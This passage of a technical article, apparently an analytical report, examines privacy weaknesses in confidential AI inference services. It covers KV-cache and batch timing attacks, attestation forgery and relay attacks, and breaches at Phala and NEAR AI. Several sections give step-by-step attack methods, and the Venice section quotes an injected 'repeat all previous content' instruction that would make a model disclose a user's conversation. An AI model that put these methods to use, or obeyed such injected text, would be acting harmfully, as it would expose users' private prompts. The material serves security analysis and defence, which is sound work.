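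Some services also leak information through speculative decoding, in which a fast method proposes several tokens and the main model keeps those that match its own predictions. Predictable text therefore arrives in longer bursts. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* reproduces the abstract of a study that used these patterns to identify which of 50 prompts a user had sent. Accuracy was above 75% for all four speculative decoding methods tested. When the model's output was more random, accuracy for one method fell to 24%, still twelve times the 2% expected from guessing.

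The thorough remedy is to send packets of equal size at a constant rate. *The Inevitability of Side-Channel Leakage in Encrypted Traffic* (2026) reports that such schemes add more than 100% to bandwidth, and that one strong defence added 135% to bandwidth and 78% to delay on the anonymity network Tor. Those figures come from web browsing. A 500-token chat reply contains only about 2 kilobytes of text, so a chat service can tolerate the extra bandwidth more easily than the delay. The service could also pad each complete reply to a standard length before sending it, but the user would then have to wait for the whole reply.

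### Shared prompt caches

A language model computes intermediate values for every token in a prompt and stores them in the KV cache. Many servers keep these values afterwards. If a later prompt begins with the same words, the server reuses the values up to the first difference, so the reply starts sooner.

This lets one customer learn about another. Suppose a user has asked for "a warning letter to our employee Maria Keller". The attacker sends the same opening with different first names and times each reply. The reply to "Maria" comes faster, so the attacker keeps that name and moves on to surnames. Guessing one token at a time, like the byte-by-byte guessing in Heracles, keeps the number of guesses small. With 1,000 plausible candidates per token, five unknown tokens take at most 5,000 guesses. The attack is much harder if the server reuses values only in blocks of several tokens, because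 the attacker then has to guess a whole block at once.

The attacker needs only an ordinary account. A CVM does not stop the attack, because the cache is inside the protected guest and the attacker is one of the guest's legitimate users. The host can also attack if the service moves cached values out of the GPU to save space. Jo and colleagues mention earlier attacks on confidential services that worked this way, so the service has to encrypt the values before they leave the GPU.

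In *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (2024), researchers could tell with 99% accuracy whether a given token was in the cache. They also found that Claude, DeepSeek and Azure OpenAI each used shared caches at the time.

The signal is much weaker on a busy server. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, timed pairs of cached and uncached requests on a live server running a model with eight billion parameters. The cached request was faster in 79% of pairs under the server's normal traffic, but in only 63% when two simulated users kept the server busy. Chance would give 50%. An attacker can improve accuracy by repeating each test and taking the majority result. If the errors were independent, nine repeats would raise accuracy from 63% to about 80%. But each test puts the attacker's own guess into the cache, so the attacker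 would have to clear it before trying again. Heavy load slows the attack but does not rule it out, and Abu Bakar does not count it as a defence.

The usual defence is to separate caches by user. In the open-source serving program vLLM, a request can carry a secret value called a salt, and only requests with the same salt share cached values. GitLab's *CVE-2025-46570* (2025) lists the timing leak as a vulnerability in vLLM. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* states that different organisations never share caches. That protects customers from each other, but if a company sends all its users' prompts through a single account, those users might still be able to probe each other. Outsiders can check whether a provider shares caches between accounts by using the method in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). One account sends a prompt, a second account repeats it, and a statistical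 test shows whether the second account's replies start sooner than they do for random prompts.

Salting in vLLM's *prefix caching* reduces performance unless users have little text in common, though the documentation says it protects users "without compromising performance". Yan and Zhang (2026) found in *Mirage* that isolating users lengthened the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model under moderate load, and several times over on smaller models as load rose. Users would still benefit from the cache within their own conversations. A provider could recover some of the lost benefit by sharing only the cache for its public instructions and isolating everything that users typed.

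Yan and Zhang propose to keep sharing the cache but hide the timing difference between cached and uncached prompts. Their system counts how many different continuations of a sensitive prompt opening arrive. When the count becomes suspiciously high, it delays replies so that cached prompts appear uncached, while the GPU does other work. This reduced the success rate of three known attacks to nearly that of guessing, and only people using the probed opening wait longer. The system doesn't delay the first few probes, because guessing a long secret takes many attempts. Those few might be enough to reveal a secret with only two possible values, such as whether a test was positive.

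### Shared batches

Providers save money by running several users' requests through the model in a batch. In *Quantamination*, Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) found that a common setting makes requests in the same batch affect one another's answers, which should not happen.

To save time and memory, many servers round the model's intermediate values to 8-bit numbers. One way to do this uses a single step size for the whole batch:

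step = (largest value − smallest value) / 255

Suppose the smallest value in a batch is 0, the largest is the victim's, and one of the attacker's values is 0.513. If the victim's largest value is 2.55, the step is 0.01 and the attacker's value rounds to 0.51. If it is 5.10, the step is 0.02 and the attacker's value rounds to 0.52, so the victim's text affects the attacker's result.

The attacker runs a copy of the model, pairs their own text with each token the victim might have, and looks for the one that reproduces the probabilities the service returned. In batches of two, this recovered 99.6–100% of the victim's tokens. In a larger batch, the attacker could fill all but one of the places with copies of the same request. They would still have to share a batch with the victim for long enough, know the model and see exact probabilities. Differences in hardware and software between servers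 would also make the probabilities harder to match.

Confidential mode does not prevent this, because it separates virtual machines, not users whose requests share a virtual machine. Computing a separate step size for each token removes the leak, tends to preserve accuracy better and can be faster on modern GPUs. Many servers already do this, but Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM used the leaky setting by default when it rounded values to its 8-bit floating-point format on the fly. Users cannot see which setting a provider has chosen, and could learn it from an attestation only if the attestation's measurements covered the serving program's configuration.

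## What remote attestation proves and how it can be defeated

Services include their settings and the rest of their software in an attestation through a chain of measurements, in which each piece of software records the next before starting it.

### From launch to the first prompt

Before a guest's firmware runs, the AMD Secure Processor or Intel's TDX module hashes it and stores the result in a register that the host cannot change. The firmware then hashes the kernel and its start-up options, the kernel can do the same for the programs it loads, and so on. Several of these later measurements usually share one register. Google Cloud gives the rule for adding to it:

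new value = hash(old value ∥ hash(measured data))

The symbol ∥ joins two strings end to end. The final value depends on every component and their order. Nobody can reverse a hash, so software that starts later cannot erase the record of earlier components. The guest also keeps a log of the individual measurements, and anyone checking the register can recompute the final value from the log and see whether it matches.

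TDX has hardware-protected registers for measurements taken after launch, but SEV-SNP's hardware records only the launch. An SEV-SNP service can include the kernel's expected hash in the launch measurement and have the firmware refuse to start any other kernel. It can also use a virtual TPM, a software imitation of the security chip in ordinary PCs, but the customer then has to trust whoever runs that software.

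Scopelliti, Baumann and Mühlberg, in *Understanding Trust Relationships in Cloud-Based Confidential Computing*, describe how a client uses the measurements. With a random challenge added, the exchange goes like this:

1. The client sends a nonce, a random number it has never used before.
2. Software in the guest creates a new pair of keys, one private and one public. It asks the hardware for an attestation report, and puts the nonce and a hash of the public key in a field that the guest can fill as it likes.
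3. The hardware adds the measurements and its own firmware versions, then signs the report. An AMD chip signs with a key derived from a secret inside it. An Intel chip uses such a key to certify a second key, which signs the report.
4. The client checks the signature and follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the vendor's root certificate.
5. The client looks for its nonce, which rules out a recording of an old report, and checks that the hash matches the public key the server has offered.
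6. The client compares the measurements with the values it expects, which the provider may have published. If they match, it uses the public key to set up an encrypted channel and sends the prompt.

A chat user never sees the attestation process, because the application checks the evidence itself or asks an outside verifier to do it. Scopelliti and colleagues point out that using an outside verifier only moves the trust to another company. The customer can avoid relying on that company by inspecting the source code, building the software and calculating the expected measurements independently.

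### One changed file

Suppose an insider edits a file on a service's disk so that the service logs every prompt. The service protects the disk with dm-verity, a Linux feature that hashes each block of data, then hashes those hashes together until a single root hash remains. The root hash is in the kernel's start-up options, which the firmware measures.

In a toy version, each file fills one block, and the hash of two numbers a and b is the last two digits of 3a + 7b. The register holds 22 before the firmware adds the root hash.

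| Value | Original disk | One file changed |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four files | 12, 47, 30, 81 | 12, 47, 31, 81 |
| First pair combined | 65 | 65 |
| Second pair combined | 57 | 60 |
| Root hash | 94 | 15 |
| Register | 24 | 71 |

The provider has published 24. The attestation report contains 71, so the client refuses to send the prompt.

The insider could instead leave 94 in the start-up options and change only the file. The register would then show 24, but the kernel checks each block as it reads it and rejects the altered file because it no longer leads to 94. The insider could easily find a different set of files that also gives 24 with the toy hash, but nobody knows how to do this with SHA-384, the hash that both vendors use for the launch measurement.

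Legitimate updates change the register, as sabotage does. Google Cloud warns that this makes register values an awkward basis for a policy. The provider must publish new values with every update. Clients must also stop accepting the old values, or an attacker can run an old version with known flaws.

If nobody has stolen the signing key, a valid attestation report shows that some genuine chip, running the stated firmware version, loaded software with the reported measurements. The nonce shows that the hardware signed the report after the client requested it.

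An attestation report does not show that the software is free of flaws. If an attacker takes over the guest through a bug after launch, the launch measurements stay the same. Scopelliti and colleagues also warn that the agents cloud companies install in guests can add packages or change who is allowed to log in. The report does not show that the host is honest either, because it is the same whether or not the host is recording the guest's page faults. It also does not show whether the chip is in the provider's data centre or somewhere an attacker controls. Attestation also depends on the client making the checks, which a developer mode may let it skip.

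### The stolen seed of AMD's Milan processors

Anyone who has the signing key can sign an attestation report containing any measurements they like. The TEE.fail attack used an interposer to extract such a key from an Intel server. Shen and Qin needed only software to do the equivalent on AMD's third-generation EPYC processors (Milan), the first to support SEV-SNP.

AMD had designed SEV-SNP to limit the damage from a theft of this kind. In earlier versions of SEV, a chip used the same key whatever firmware it ran. In 2019, researchers showed that an attacker could install old firmware with a known flaw, extract the key and forge reports for the newest version. On SEV-SNP, each firmware version therefore has its own key. The chip contains a secret root seed and hashes it repeatedly:

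seed(255) = root seed

seed(v − 1) = hash(seed(v))

Firmware with version number v gets a key derived from seed(v). Someone who breaks version 3 can calculate the seeds for versions 2, 1 and 0, but would have to reverse the hash to get the seed for version 4. The real chip repeats this scheme for three layers of firmware.

Shen and Qin first had to run their own code on the AMD Secure Processor. Milan checks AMD's signature on the encrypted firmware before decrypting it, so an attacker can substitute a different decryption key and change the decrypted bytes without invalidating the signature. Nearly all keys produce garbage, but after about 2^32 attempts, which take a few minutes, an attacker can expect to find one that turns the first four bytes into an instruction to jump elsewhere in memory. Shen and Qin had already put their own program there by loading a bootloader that failed its signature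 check, which the chip doesn't clear from memory.

AMD had addressed this flaw in 2021 by raising the firmware's version number. Attackers could still install the old firmware and take control of it, but they would get only the old version's key.

The second step, which Shen and Qin call BadFuse, removed that limit. Milan stores the root seed in fuses, and burning a fuse permanently changes its bit from 0 to 1. After start-up the chip blocks reading these fuses, but not burning them. The attacker burns one fuse, restarts the server and checks whether the attestation key has changed, which happens only if the bit was 0. Repeating this for all 256 bits reveals the whole seed. In a quicker method, the researchers burned a hash of their own public key into the chip, so that it accepted firmware they had signed and numbered 255, the version whose seed is the root seed.

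An attacker who has the root seed can calculate the key for any firmware version, including ones AMD has not released. A client that requires the latest firmware and checks the signature correctly still can't tell an updated Milan server from one whose operator forged the report, so updating the server does not help. AMD's separate keys for cloud providers don't solve the problem either, because the chip receives them through a channel that depends on the same seed.

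The attacker must control the host and be able to rewrite its firmware and restart it, which a host administrator may be able to do. Shen and Qin have published the code. They told AMD about the first step in January 2026, and AMD issued a bulletin on it in May. They reported BadFuse in April, and AMD replied that an internal expert saw no need for action because the attack depends on the first step, which uses a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That reason is unconvincing because AMD's 2021 remedy left the old flaw in place and relied on keeping the root seed secret, and BadFuse reveals it.

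The fourth- and fifth-generation chips also check a hash of the decrypted firmware, which blocks the first step of the attack. Shen and Qin did not show whether the fuses in these chips have the same weakness, so the rest of the attack might work if someone finds another way to run code on them. For now, clients should reject reports from Milan processors. A provider could also require evidence from two independent roots of trust, as Apple does, so that an attacker with one vendor's key would still fail.

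### Genuine reports from the wrong machine

An attacker can also defeat attestation by showing the client a genuine report from a different machine. Most services attest over TLS, the standard protocol for encrypted web connections. TLS begins with a handshake, in which the client and server agree on keys and the server normally presents a certificate to prove its identity.

*Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines two protocols, one from Intel and one proposed as an internet standard, that send attestation evidence in place of the server's certificate. The client then learns what software the server runs but not whose server it is, so an attacker who controls the network can divert the connection to another machine running the same software. Sakurai argues that diversion is a threat only if the attacker can physically attack that second machine,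 since otherwise it protects the prompt as well as the first would. That is probably right, but the attacker can choose a machine they have already physically tapped at home.

In a relay attack, the client ends up sharing its encryption keys with the attacker. The simplest version works when only a nonce links the attestation to the connection:

1. The client connects to the attacker and sends its nonce.
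2. The attacker opens a separate connection to a genuine server and sends the same nonce.
3. The genuine server returns a valid report containing that nonce.
4. The attacker forwards the report to the client, which accepts it and sends the prompt to the attacker.

The attacker could then pass the prompt to the genuine server, so the user receives a normal answer and suspects nothing. An insider who controls the service's gateway would be well placed to do this.

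Including the server's public key in the report defeats this simple version of the attack, because the attacker doesn't have the matching private key. This defense fails if the private key leaks through a bug, or if someone outside the guest supplied the key and kept a copy.

Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, analysed seven ways of binding a report to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks. They tested whether, when a client accepts a report issued by the server, the client's connection always has the same secret as the connection on which the server issued the report. If it does, the client and the genuine server must be on the same connection.

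A TLS connection has several such secrets. The client and server first agree on a shared secret, then derive a handshake key to encrypt the rest of the handshake, and finally an application key to encrypt the data, in this case the prompt. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) gives the results in a fuller account.

| Bound into the report | Used by | Secrets for which the condition held |
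|---|---|---|
| Client's TLS nonce | Meta's private AI processing | None |
| A separate attestation nonce | No named product | None |
| Early exporter, a value calculated from the client's first message | No named product | Shared secret |
| Server's public key | No named product | None |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No named product | Shared secret |
| Attestation nonce and public key | Edgeless Systems' Contrast, Cocos AI, a Confidential Computing Consortium project | None |
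| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | A draft internet standard | Shared secret |

None of the seven bound the report to the application key, the key that protects the prompt. The researchers' own proposal bound it only to the handshake key, because the application key depends on every message up to the end of the server's part of the handshake, and the server has to send its evidence before that point.

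NVD's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw, covers Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 on both SEV-SNP and TDX. It describes a relay attack in which the attacker first extracts the server's private key. According to OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026), there is no complete workaround. The OpenCVE entry rates the flaw's severity at 7.5 out of 10, but classes the attack as complex and requiring local access.

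Sardar and colleagues compare this score with lower ones for attacks such as BadRAM (5.3) and Fabricked (5.9), and conclude that attested TLS is among the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is poor evidence because WireTap and TEE.fail have no score. An attacker who can take a private key out of a guest may also be able to take the prompts directly, in which case the relay matters less. The nonce-only method, which the researchers attribute to Meta, is more worrying because it needs no stolen key. But they demonstrated the weakness in a model and report no attack on Meta's running service. The developers Edgeless Systems, Cocos AI and Privasys have acknowledged the problem, but Meta is not on the researchers' list of vendors that have.

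Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues that the research broke one way of binding attestation to a connection, not the underlying hardware. Van Lare's company, Anjuna, sells an alternative, but the distinction is correct. The flaw, unlike the memory taps, can therefore be fixed with software updates.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a working group on attested connections. Sardar (2026) describes it as the IETF's first group with formal analysis in its charter. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn in July 2026, and the consortium archived its code. Two other drafts that attest during the handshake remain, and Sardar and colleagues consider both vulnerable.

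*Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026) describes their preferred solution, which is to attest after the handshake. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake. The client then requests further proof of identity, and the server replies with its attestation evidence in a message tied to the connection's keys. All the keys exist by then, so the timing problem disappears. Sardar and colleagues say they believe this method can bind the report to the application key, whereas they have proved that the seven others fail. Since Sardar leads both the attack research and the proposed replacement, the replacement deserves independent analysis.

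It also creates a new risk that an application will send protected data before the client has checked the attestation, because the connection already works by then. According to the minutes of a 2025 meeting of the IETF's *SEAT* working group, Paul Wouters doubted that formal analysis could ensure that an application waits. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) offers a practical safeguard for a related design, in which the server attests its contribution to the shared secret during the handshake. A gate on the client holds back all protected data until the client has verified the evidence, and drops the data if the check fails.

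### What commercial clouds let customers check

A genuine report from the right machine still covers only what someone measured. Scopelliti and colleagues divide attestation into five levels:

| Level | What the customer can verify |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing |
| 1 | A genuine, up-to-date chip isolates the guest |
| 2 | The guest's firmware as well |
| 3 | The kernel and its start-up options as well |
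| 4 | The operating system and applications as well |

Attestation can be worthless if the customer stops checking too early. If a customer checks the chip and firmware but not the kernel, an attacker can load a malicious operating system that requests a report and puts the attacker's public key in the report's free field. The signature and firmware measurement are both correct, so the customer opens a channel to the attacker's own machine, which needs no protection.

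In March 2024, the researchers tested SEV-SNP guests on the three large clouds that rented them on demand. All three reached level 4 if the customer trusted the cloud company's software and statements. Without that trust, which confidential computing is supposed to make unnecessary, they reached much lower levels.

| Cloud | Level without trusting the provider | What prevented a higher level |
|---|---|---|
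| Amazon Web Services | 2 | The hypervisor ran the virtual TPM that recorded the kernel |
| Google Cloud | 1 | Customers could not inspect the firmware |
| Microsoft Azure | 0 | The hardware's report dated from start-up and contained no nonce from the customer |

On Azure, a customer could not tell a current report from a replayed one. Amazon did best because it published firmware source code that customers could build themselves, and the researchers confirmed the measurement matched.

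Google has since begun publishing signed endorsements of its firmware, so a customer can check that the measured firmware is one Google released. This check would expose an administrator who had replaced the firmware, but the customer still needs the source code to know what Google's version does. Google Cloud also offers TDX guests, whose measurements all go into the TDX module, which Google does not control. On its SEV-SNP guests, the kernel and application measurements still go into a virtual TPM that Google's hypervisor manages. A customer who wants to verify the whole software stack on Google Cloud is therefore better off with TDX.

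Azure runs its virtual TPM inside the protected guest, isolated from the hypervisor. But in July 2025, Sardar (2025) was still asking who owns the seed for that TPM's main key and who signs the key. Whoever holds the seed may be able to attest to false measurements.

A service can measure its firmware, kernel and disk and still miss something the host supplies, such as the hardware tables used in the BadAML attack. GitLab Advisory Database's *Contrast BadAML injection allows arbitrary code execution* (2026) records that a hostile host could use these tables to run its own code in guests protected by Contrast, a product designed for use on hostile hosts. The launch measurement does not cover the tables, so a client comparing that measurement with the published value would not have detected the attack.

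## Access through the service's own software and staff

A server can run exactly the software its provider has published, pass attestation, and still expose prompts if that software gives someone a way to read them. Code inside the protected guest can read text directly because the processor decrypts memory for it, whereas attackers who watch memory accesses or tap the wires have to recover the text from outside.

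By changing one setting, an engineer can turn on request logging inside the guest and get every user's prompts verbatim. This takes far less effort than the attack in TDXRay, where the host had to spend hours mapping a tokenizer and still recovered text with errors.

### How operators get into their own guests

Companies need to find out why a server has crashed or slowed down. Many of the usual tools read whatever the server is processing, so each one running inside a CVM provides a way for that data to leave it.

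| Route | Ordinary use | How it can expose prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Remote shell | An engineer logs in and types commands | With administrator rights, the engineer can read any program's memory or install new software |
| Debug mode | Developers examine a test guest from the host | The hardware lets the host read private memory |
| Log exporter | Sends errors and request records to a central store | One careless line of code copies the prompt into a record that leaves the guest |
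| Crash dump | Saves a failed program's memory for later study | The saved memory contains the prompts the program was handling |
| Monitoring agent | Reports load, faults and suspicious activity | It often has administrator rights and may take orders from a server outside |
| Model-update route | Loads new weights without a restart | The sender may be able to include code that the server then runs |

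A client can detect some of these access routes. The signed reports of TDX and SEV-SNP show whether debug mode is allowed, so a client can refuse a guest that allows it. A shell or log exporter is part of the measured software, and anyone who reads the source code can find it. But the launch measurement doesn't cover commands an engineer later types into the shell, so the routes that accept new instructions after launch are the most dangerous.

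A provider can keep a shell on its live servers but forbid staff to use it there. It can also require a second person's approval and record every session. These policies work only as long as staff obey them, nobody steals a password and no court orders an exception. Alternatively, the provider can build a guest virtual machine that has no shell, logs only a fixed list of fields such as error codes, and cannot load code after launch. Even an administrator with every password then has no command that returns a user's prompt. One of Apple's design requirements for Private Cloud Compute is that nobody has privileged access to running servers.

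Even this protection holds for only one version of the software at a time, because the staff who removed the shell can put it back in the next release. That release would have a different measurement, so users are protected if their clients reject it or if outsiders can inspect it before clients accept it. The restrictions also make debugging harder, because when the permitted log fields don't explain a server failure, engineers have to reproduce it without seeing the prompt that caused it.

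### Two million planted secrets

Most AI services offer only a policy. Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider promises not to routinely store prompts and answers after processing them, but customers normally can't check whether it keeps the promise. The industrial security company Dragos tested this with canaries, which are fake secrets that reveal when someone uses them. In *Three breaches, endless leaks*, Dragos's chief research officer, HD Moore (2026), reports that the company put canaries in two million prompts and found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored ZDR settings.

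From July to November 2026, Moore's team sent the prompts to popular AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and working credentials, including keys to empty Amazon Web Services accounts. When someone used a key, the team knew that someone had read the prompt. Each key appeared in only one prompt, so the team also knew which prompt it was and when and where they had sent it.

Constantin (2026) reports in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the earliest breach dated back to mid-July and that none of the three providers knew of the intruders until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, attackers took every request that Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred keys. The attackers tried some of the keys within hours, searched for more credentials and attempted to create their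 own users. The same servers handled real customers' requests, so Dragos considers it almost certain that the attackers copied those too.

The anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) reports that some of the requests stolen in the other two breaches were marked ZDR. The marking governs what a provider stores after it has answered, but an intruder can copy a prompt while the server is still processing it.

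Other prompts leaked without a break-in. In one marketplace, where requests go to whichever reseller charges the least, sellers could log and keep what customers sent. The sellers that Dragos traced looked like individuals on home internet connections, and they tried to log in to the researchers' test servers. Separately, a Chinese AI lab's systems opened the web addresses in more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to its models, including about two-thirds of those marked ZDR (zero data retention) or "no data collection".

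MiniMax, a Chinese model developer, published an explanation of similar behaviour on 24 November, though the anoni.net community does not identify it as the lab in question. A security monitoring system had extracted web addresses from some requests forwarded by other services, stored them in logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked ZDR. MiniMax says it has switched the mechanism off on the routes it has confirmed and deleted the stored addresses. Apart from the visits to those addresses, it found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. If that account is right, the normal operation of MiniMax's own security tool broke the privacy promise, without anyone intending to spy on users.

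Many customers reach these providers through OpenRouter, which forwards each request to one of many companies running the models. In *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), OpenRouter announced on 22 November that it had removed three providers, withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (a provider's entry points for particular models) and notified potentially affected customers. Some of the 125 lost their status only as a precaution. OpenRouter found no breach of its own systems. It is adapting the canary method for continuous use, checking whether providers secretly forward requests to others, and demanding assurances before it restores any endpoint's status.

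The use of a canary key is good evidence of a leak, but prompts can leak without anyone using the keys, because an intruder who is looking for business secrets or suspects a trap will leave them alone. A used key also doesn't show where the prompt leaked, and in a chain of resellers every company can read the whole conversation. If the prompts had been encrypted all the way from the client to a CVM, the resellers would have carried only ciphertext. Encryption would have helped against the intruders only if they had broken into the host or the network but not the guest.

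### Phala's bypass mode

Phala, one of the providers caught up in the campaign, runs only confidential inference. The TEE.fail researchers had attacked its dstack toolkit the year before. As of 1 December, OpenRouter had not named the three removed providers, but Miller (2026) writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, citing a post on X, that Phala was apparently one of them. OpenRouter lists an incident report from Phala among the notices it has received. It had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November.

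According to Miller, the breached server handled customers' prompts while running in a developer bypass mode, which lets developers test software without the full set of protections. The attacker also had to break in through Phala's monitoring dashboard, which was outside the protected environment. Miller bases this account on Phala's detailed follow-up incident report.

The hardware protection was not in use, so it did not fail. Anyone who got through the dashboard could exploit this, and presumably so could Phala's own administrators. Miller thinks the TEE would have stopped the theft if Phala had used it properly. That is plausible for an attacker who arrived from outside the guest, but customers had paid for protection that did not depend on Phala configuring every server correctly. Steve Phillips, an open-source developer, had already reported similar cases in which Phala's production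 traffic passed through software left in bypass mode.

Attestation is meant to catch this sort of mistake. A client that required a valid report from the machine about to read its prompt should have refused to send anything. But people who reach a provider through an aggregator usually leave the checking to the aggregator, and checking one machine doesn't verify any other machine the prompt passes through on the way.

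Phala's *Post-Mortem* (2026) describes an earlier break-in, around 1 June, in which an attacker used a bug in the company's cloud management interface to alter other people's CVMs. Phala fixed the bug, reversed the changes, banned the accounts involved and emailed the affected customers. The attacker didn't need access to the host, because the interface could already change customers' machines.

### The attack on NEAR AI

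At NEAR AI, another confidential inference provider, the protection was on and an attacker got inside it. The company serves models with SGLang, an open-source inference engine. SGLang has administrative routes, which are addresses that accept commands for managing the engine, and one of them loads new weights. Miller reconstructs the attack, which took place between 6 and 8 November, roughly as follows:

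1. The attacker sent a request from the internet to NEAR AI's proxy, the program that receives users' requests and passes them to the engine. The proxy should have blocked requests for administrative routes, but a bug let this one through.
2. SGLang can require an administrator's password on these routes. NEAR AI's configuration had never set one, so the engine accepted the request.
3. The engine unpacked the data in the request in a way that allowed code hidden in them to run.
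4. The attacker's code was now running inside the protected machine, where the engine handles prompts in readable form.

NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026), published on 9 November, confirms that the intruder could have observed requests on that server on 8 November, "including requests running in confidential mode". It doesn't say how many requests the server handled that day or whether the intruder read any. Forensic investigators may never find out whether the intruder read any, since a program can read another program's memory without leaving a record.

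The intruder also used the server to get into the company's other systems, and downloaded names, email addresses and some billing details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product. They also reached 18 AI agents on an older system that had no hardware protection, and retrieved their chat histories, settings and logs. Logs also contained two customers' access keys. The company found no sign that the intruder had opened stored conversations or uploaded files from the chat product. Although a CVM keeps outsiders from looking in, it does not by itself stop code running inside it from connecting to whatever the guest can reach.

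NEAR AI revoked sessions and administrators' credentials, took the old chat product offline, installed a fix on all its inference servers and reported the flaw to SGLang's developers. NEAR AI argues in its report that confidential computing protects data from the operator and the host but cannot protect against a vulnerability in the software inside. The point about software is right, since the hardware worked as designed and the attack went through the software it was protecting. But the report overstates the protection from the operator during the period when both flaws were open, because an employee who knew about them could have sent the same request as the outsider.

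The missing password was in a configuration file that anyone could read. Volunteer auditors had flagged it as early as August but had not found the rest of the route. An attestation covering that file would have correctly confirmed that the server was running the insecure configuration.

### The reply key in Venice's encryption

Venice resells access to models running on other companies' protected machines, and offers end-to-end encryption so that its own servers can't read the conversation. The user's app encrypts the prompt with the protected machine's public key, and the machine encrypts the answer with a public key from the user. In the format Venice uses, which NEAR AI designed, the app sends the user's key in a header outside the encryption.

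A researcher known as KTibow reported what this allows, and Miller confirms from Venice's documentation that Venice's server rewrites the header on every request. Suppose an employee at Venice wants to read a user's answers:

1. The app sends the encrypted prompt with the user's reply key in the header.
2. The employee replaces the reply key with one of their own.
3. The protected machine decrypts the prompt, generates the answer and encrypts it with the employee's key.
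4. The employee reads the answer, encrypts it again with the user's real key and sends it on. The user sees a normal reply.

The answer alone often reveals the question. KTibow says that Venice or Phala could also read the whole conversation by inserting an instruction such as "repeat all previous content". This would work wherever an intermediary can add a message to a conversation without the machine rejecting it. The intermediary would not have to decrypt the user's prompt, because the model would repeat it in an answer that the intermediary could read.

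In this case the protocol bypassed the hardware protection. Even with flawless software and an uncompromised chip, the protected machine could encrypt the answer for the wrong person. Venice's staff and anyone who breaks into its servers could exploit the flaw, and these are the people the encryption was meant to exclude. KTibow's report describes what they could do and is not evidence that anyone has done it.

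The remedy is to put the reply key inside the encrypted prompt, where an intermediary cannot see it or replace it without destroying the message. Encrypting the whole conversation as one unit, which the machine rejects if it has been altered, would also stop an intermediary from adding instructions. The weakness resembles those in attested TLS, where a client checks that a machine is genuine but nothing ties that check to the key protecting the client's data.

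### The serving stack as trusted code

A provider can move an existing service into a CVM almost unchanged, which is a large part of the technology's appeal. But the operating system, the proxy, the serving engine and all their libraries then become part of the TCB. A flaw in any of them that lets an attacker run code may reveal every prompt on the machine.

The serving engine has to read the prompt, so a provider can't solve this by moving the engine outside. It can, however, remove parts of the engine that exist only for the operator's convenience. NEAR AI's case shows why removing them is better than restricting access to them. A password on SGLang's administrative routes would have stopped the outsider, but any employee who knew it could still have used the weight-loading route to run code beside users' prompts. Removing that route would have stopped both, though the provider would then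 have had to restart a guest to change its model.

Allowing the guest to connect only to its users also makes it harder for an intruder to reach the company's other systems. The intruder might still smuggle out other people's prompts in replies to the intruder's own requests. Giving each user a separate copy of the engine would prevent one compromised copy from exposing all users, but the provider would lose the savings from batching.

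Fixing a flaw in the service's software is also harder than on an ordinary server, because clients must stop accepting the old version's measurement. Until they do, a hostile host can start a guest with that version, direct users to it and break in through the flaw that the provider has just made public. An administrator who could never have found a flaw in the processor might manage this, since the software flaw is already known.

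Miller observes that confidential providers are overrepresented among those OpenRouter removed, since together they carry at most 0.5% of its roughly 25 trillion tokens a day. Three removals are too few to support a conclusion, and it would be better to compare by number of providers than by traffic. An ordinary service can have the same bugs and also exposes prompts to the host. The more serious concern is that the same bug can do more damage in a confidential service, because people may entrust it with things they would never type into an ordinary one.

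## Apple's design: the host inside the trusted computing base

Apple designed Private Cloud Compute (PCC) so that its own staff could not read users' prompts through any shell, log or setting. PCC handles the heavier work for Apple Intelligence, the AI features on iPhones, iPads and Macs. Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, report that the device decides when to use the cloud and does not tell the user. Even summarising an email uses the cloud, and users cannot restrict Apple Intelligence to the models on the device.

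Apple launched Private Cloud Compute (PCC) in 2024 on its own chips in its own data centres. In June 2026 it extended PCC to Google's servers and counted the host there as part of the trusted computing base, whereas confidential computing normally tries to keep the host out.

### Five requirements

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 account of the design, sets five requirements:

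| Requirement | What it demands | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | PCC uses a request only to answer it, and keeps nothing afterwards | Saving a prompt to investigate a crash |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect privacy, and engineers can analyse every component that matters to it | Relying on a load balancer that decrypts traffic |
| No privileged runtime access | Staff have no way around the protections, even in an outage, and cannot add one to a running server | An emergency shell |
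| Non-targetability | An attacker cannot go after a chosen user without attacking the whole system | Steering one person's requests to a tapped server |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that production servers run it | A privacy promise that only the company can check |

Stateless computation alone would be a promise much like zero data retention. The second and third requirements are meant to make that promise hard to break, and the fifth lets outsiders find out if Apple has broken it.

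### How Apple silicon met them

Each PCC server, or node, contains an Apple chip with a Secure Enclave, a separate security processor that iPhones also have. A request goes through four steps:

1. The user's device asks PCC's load balancer for nodes and receives a short list.
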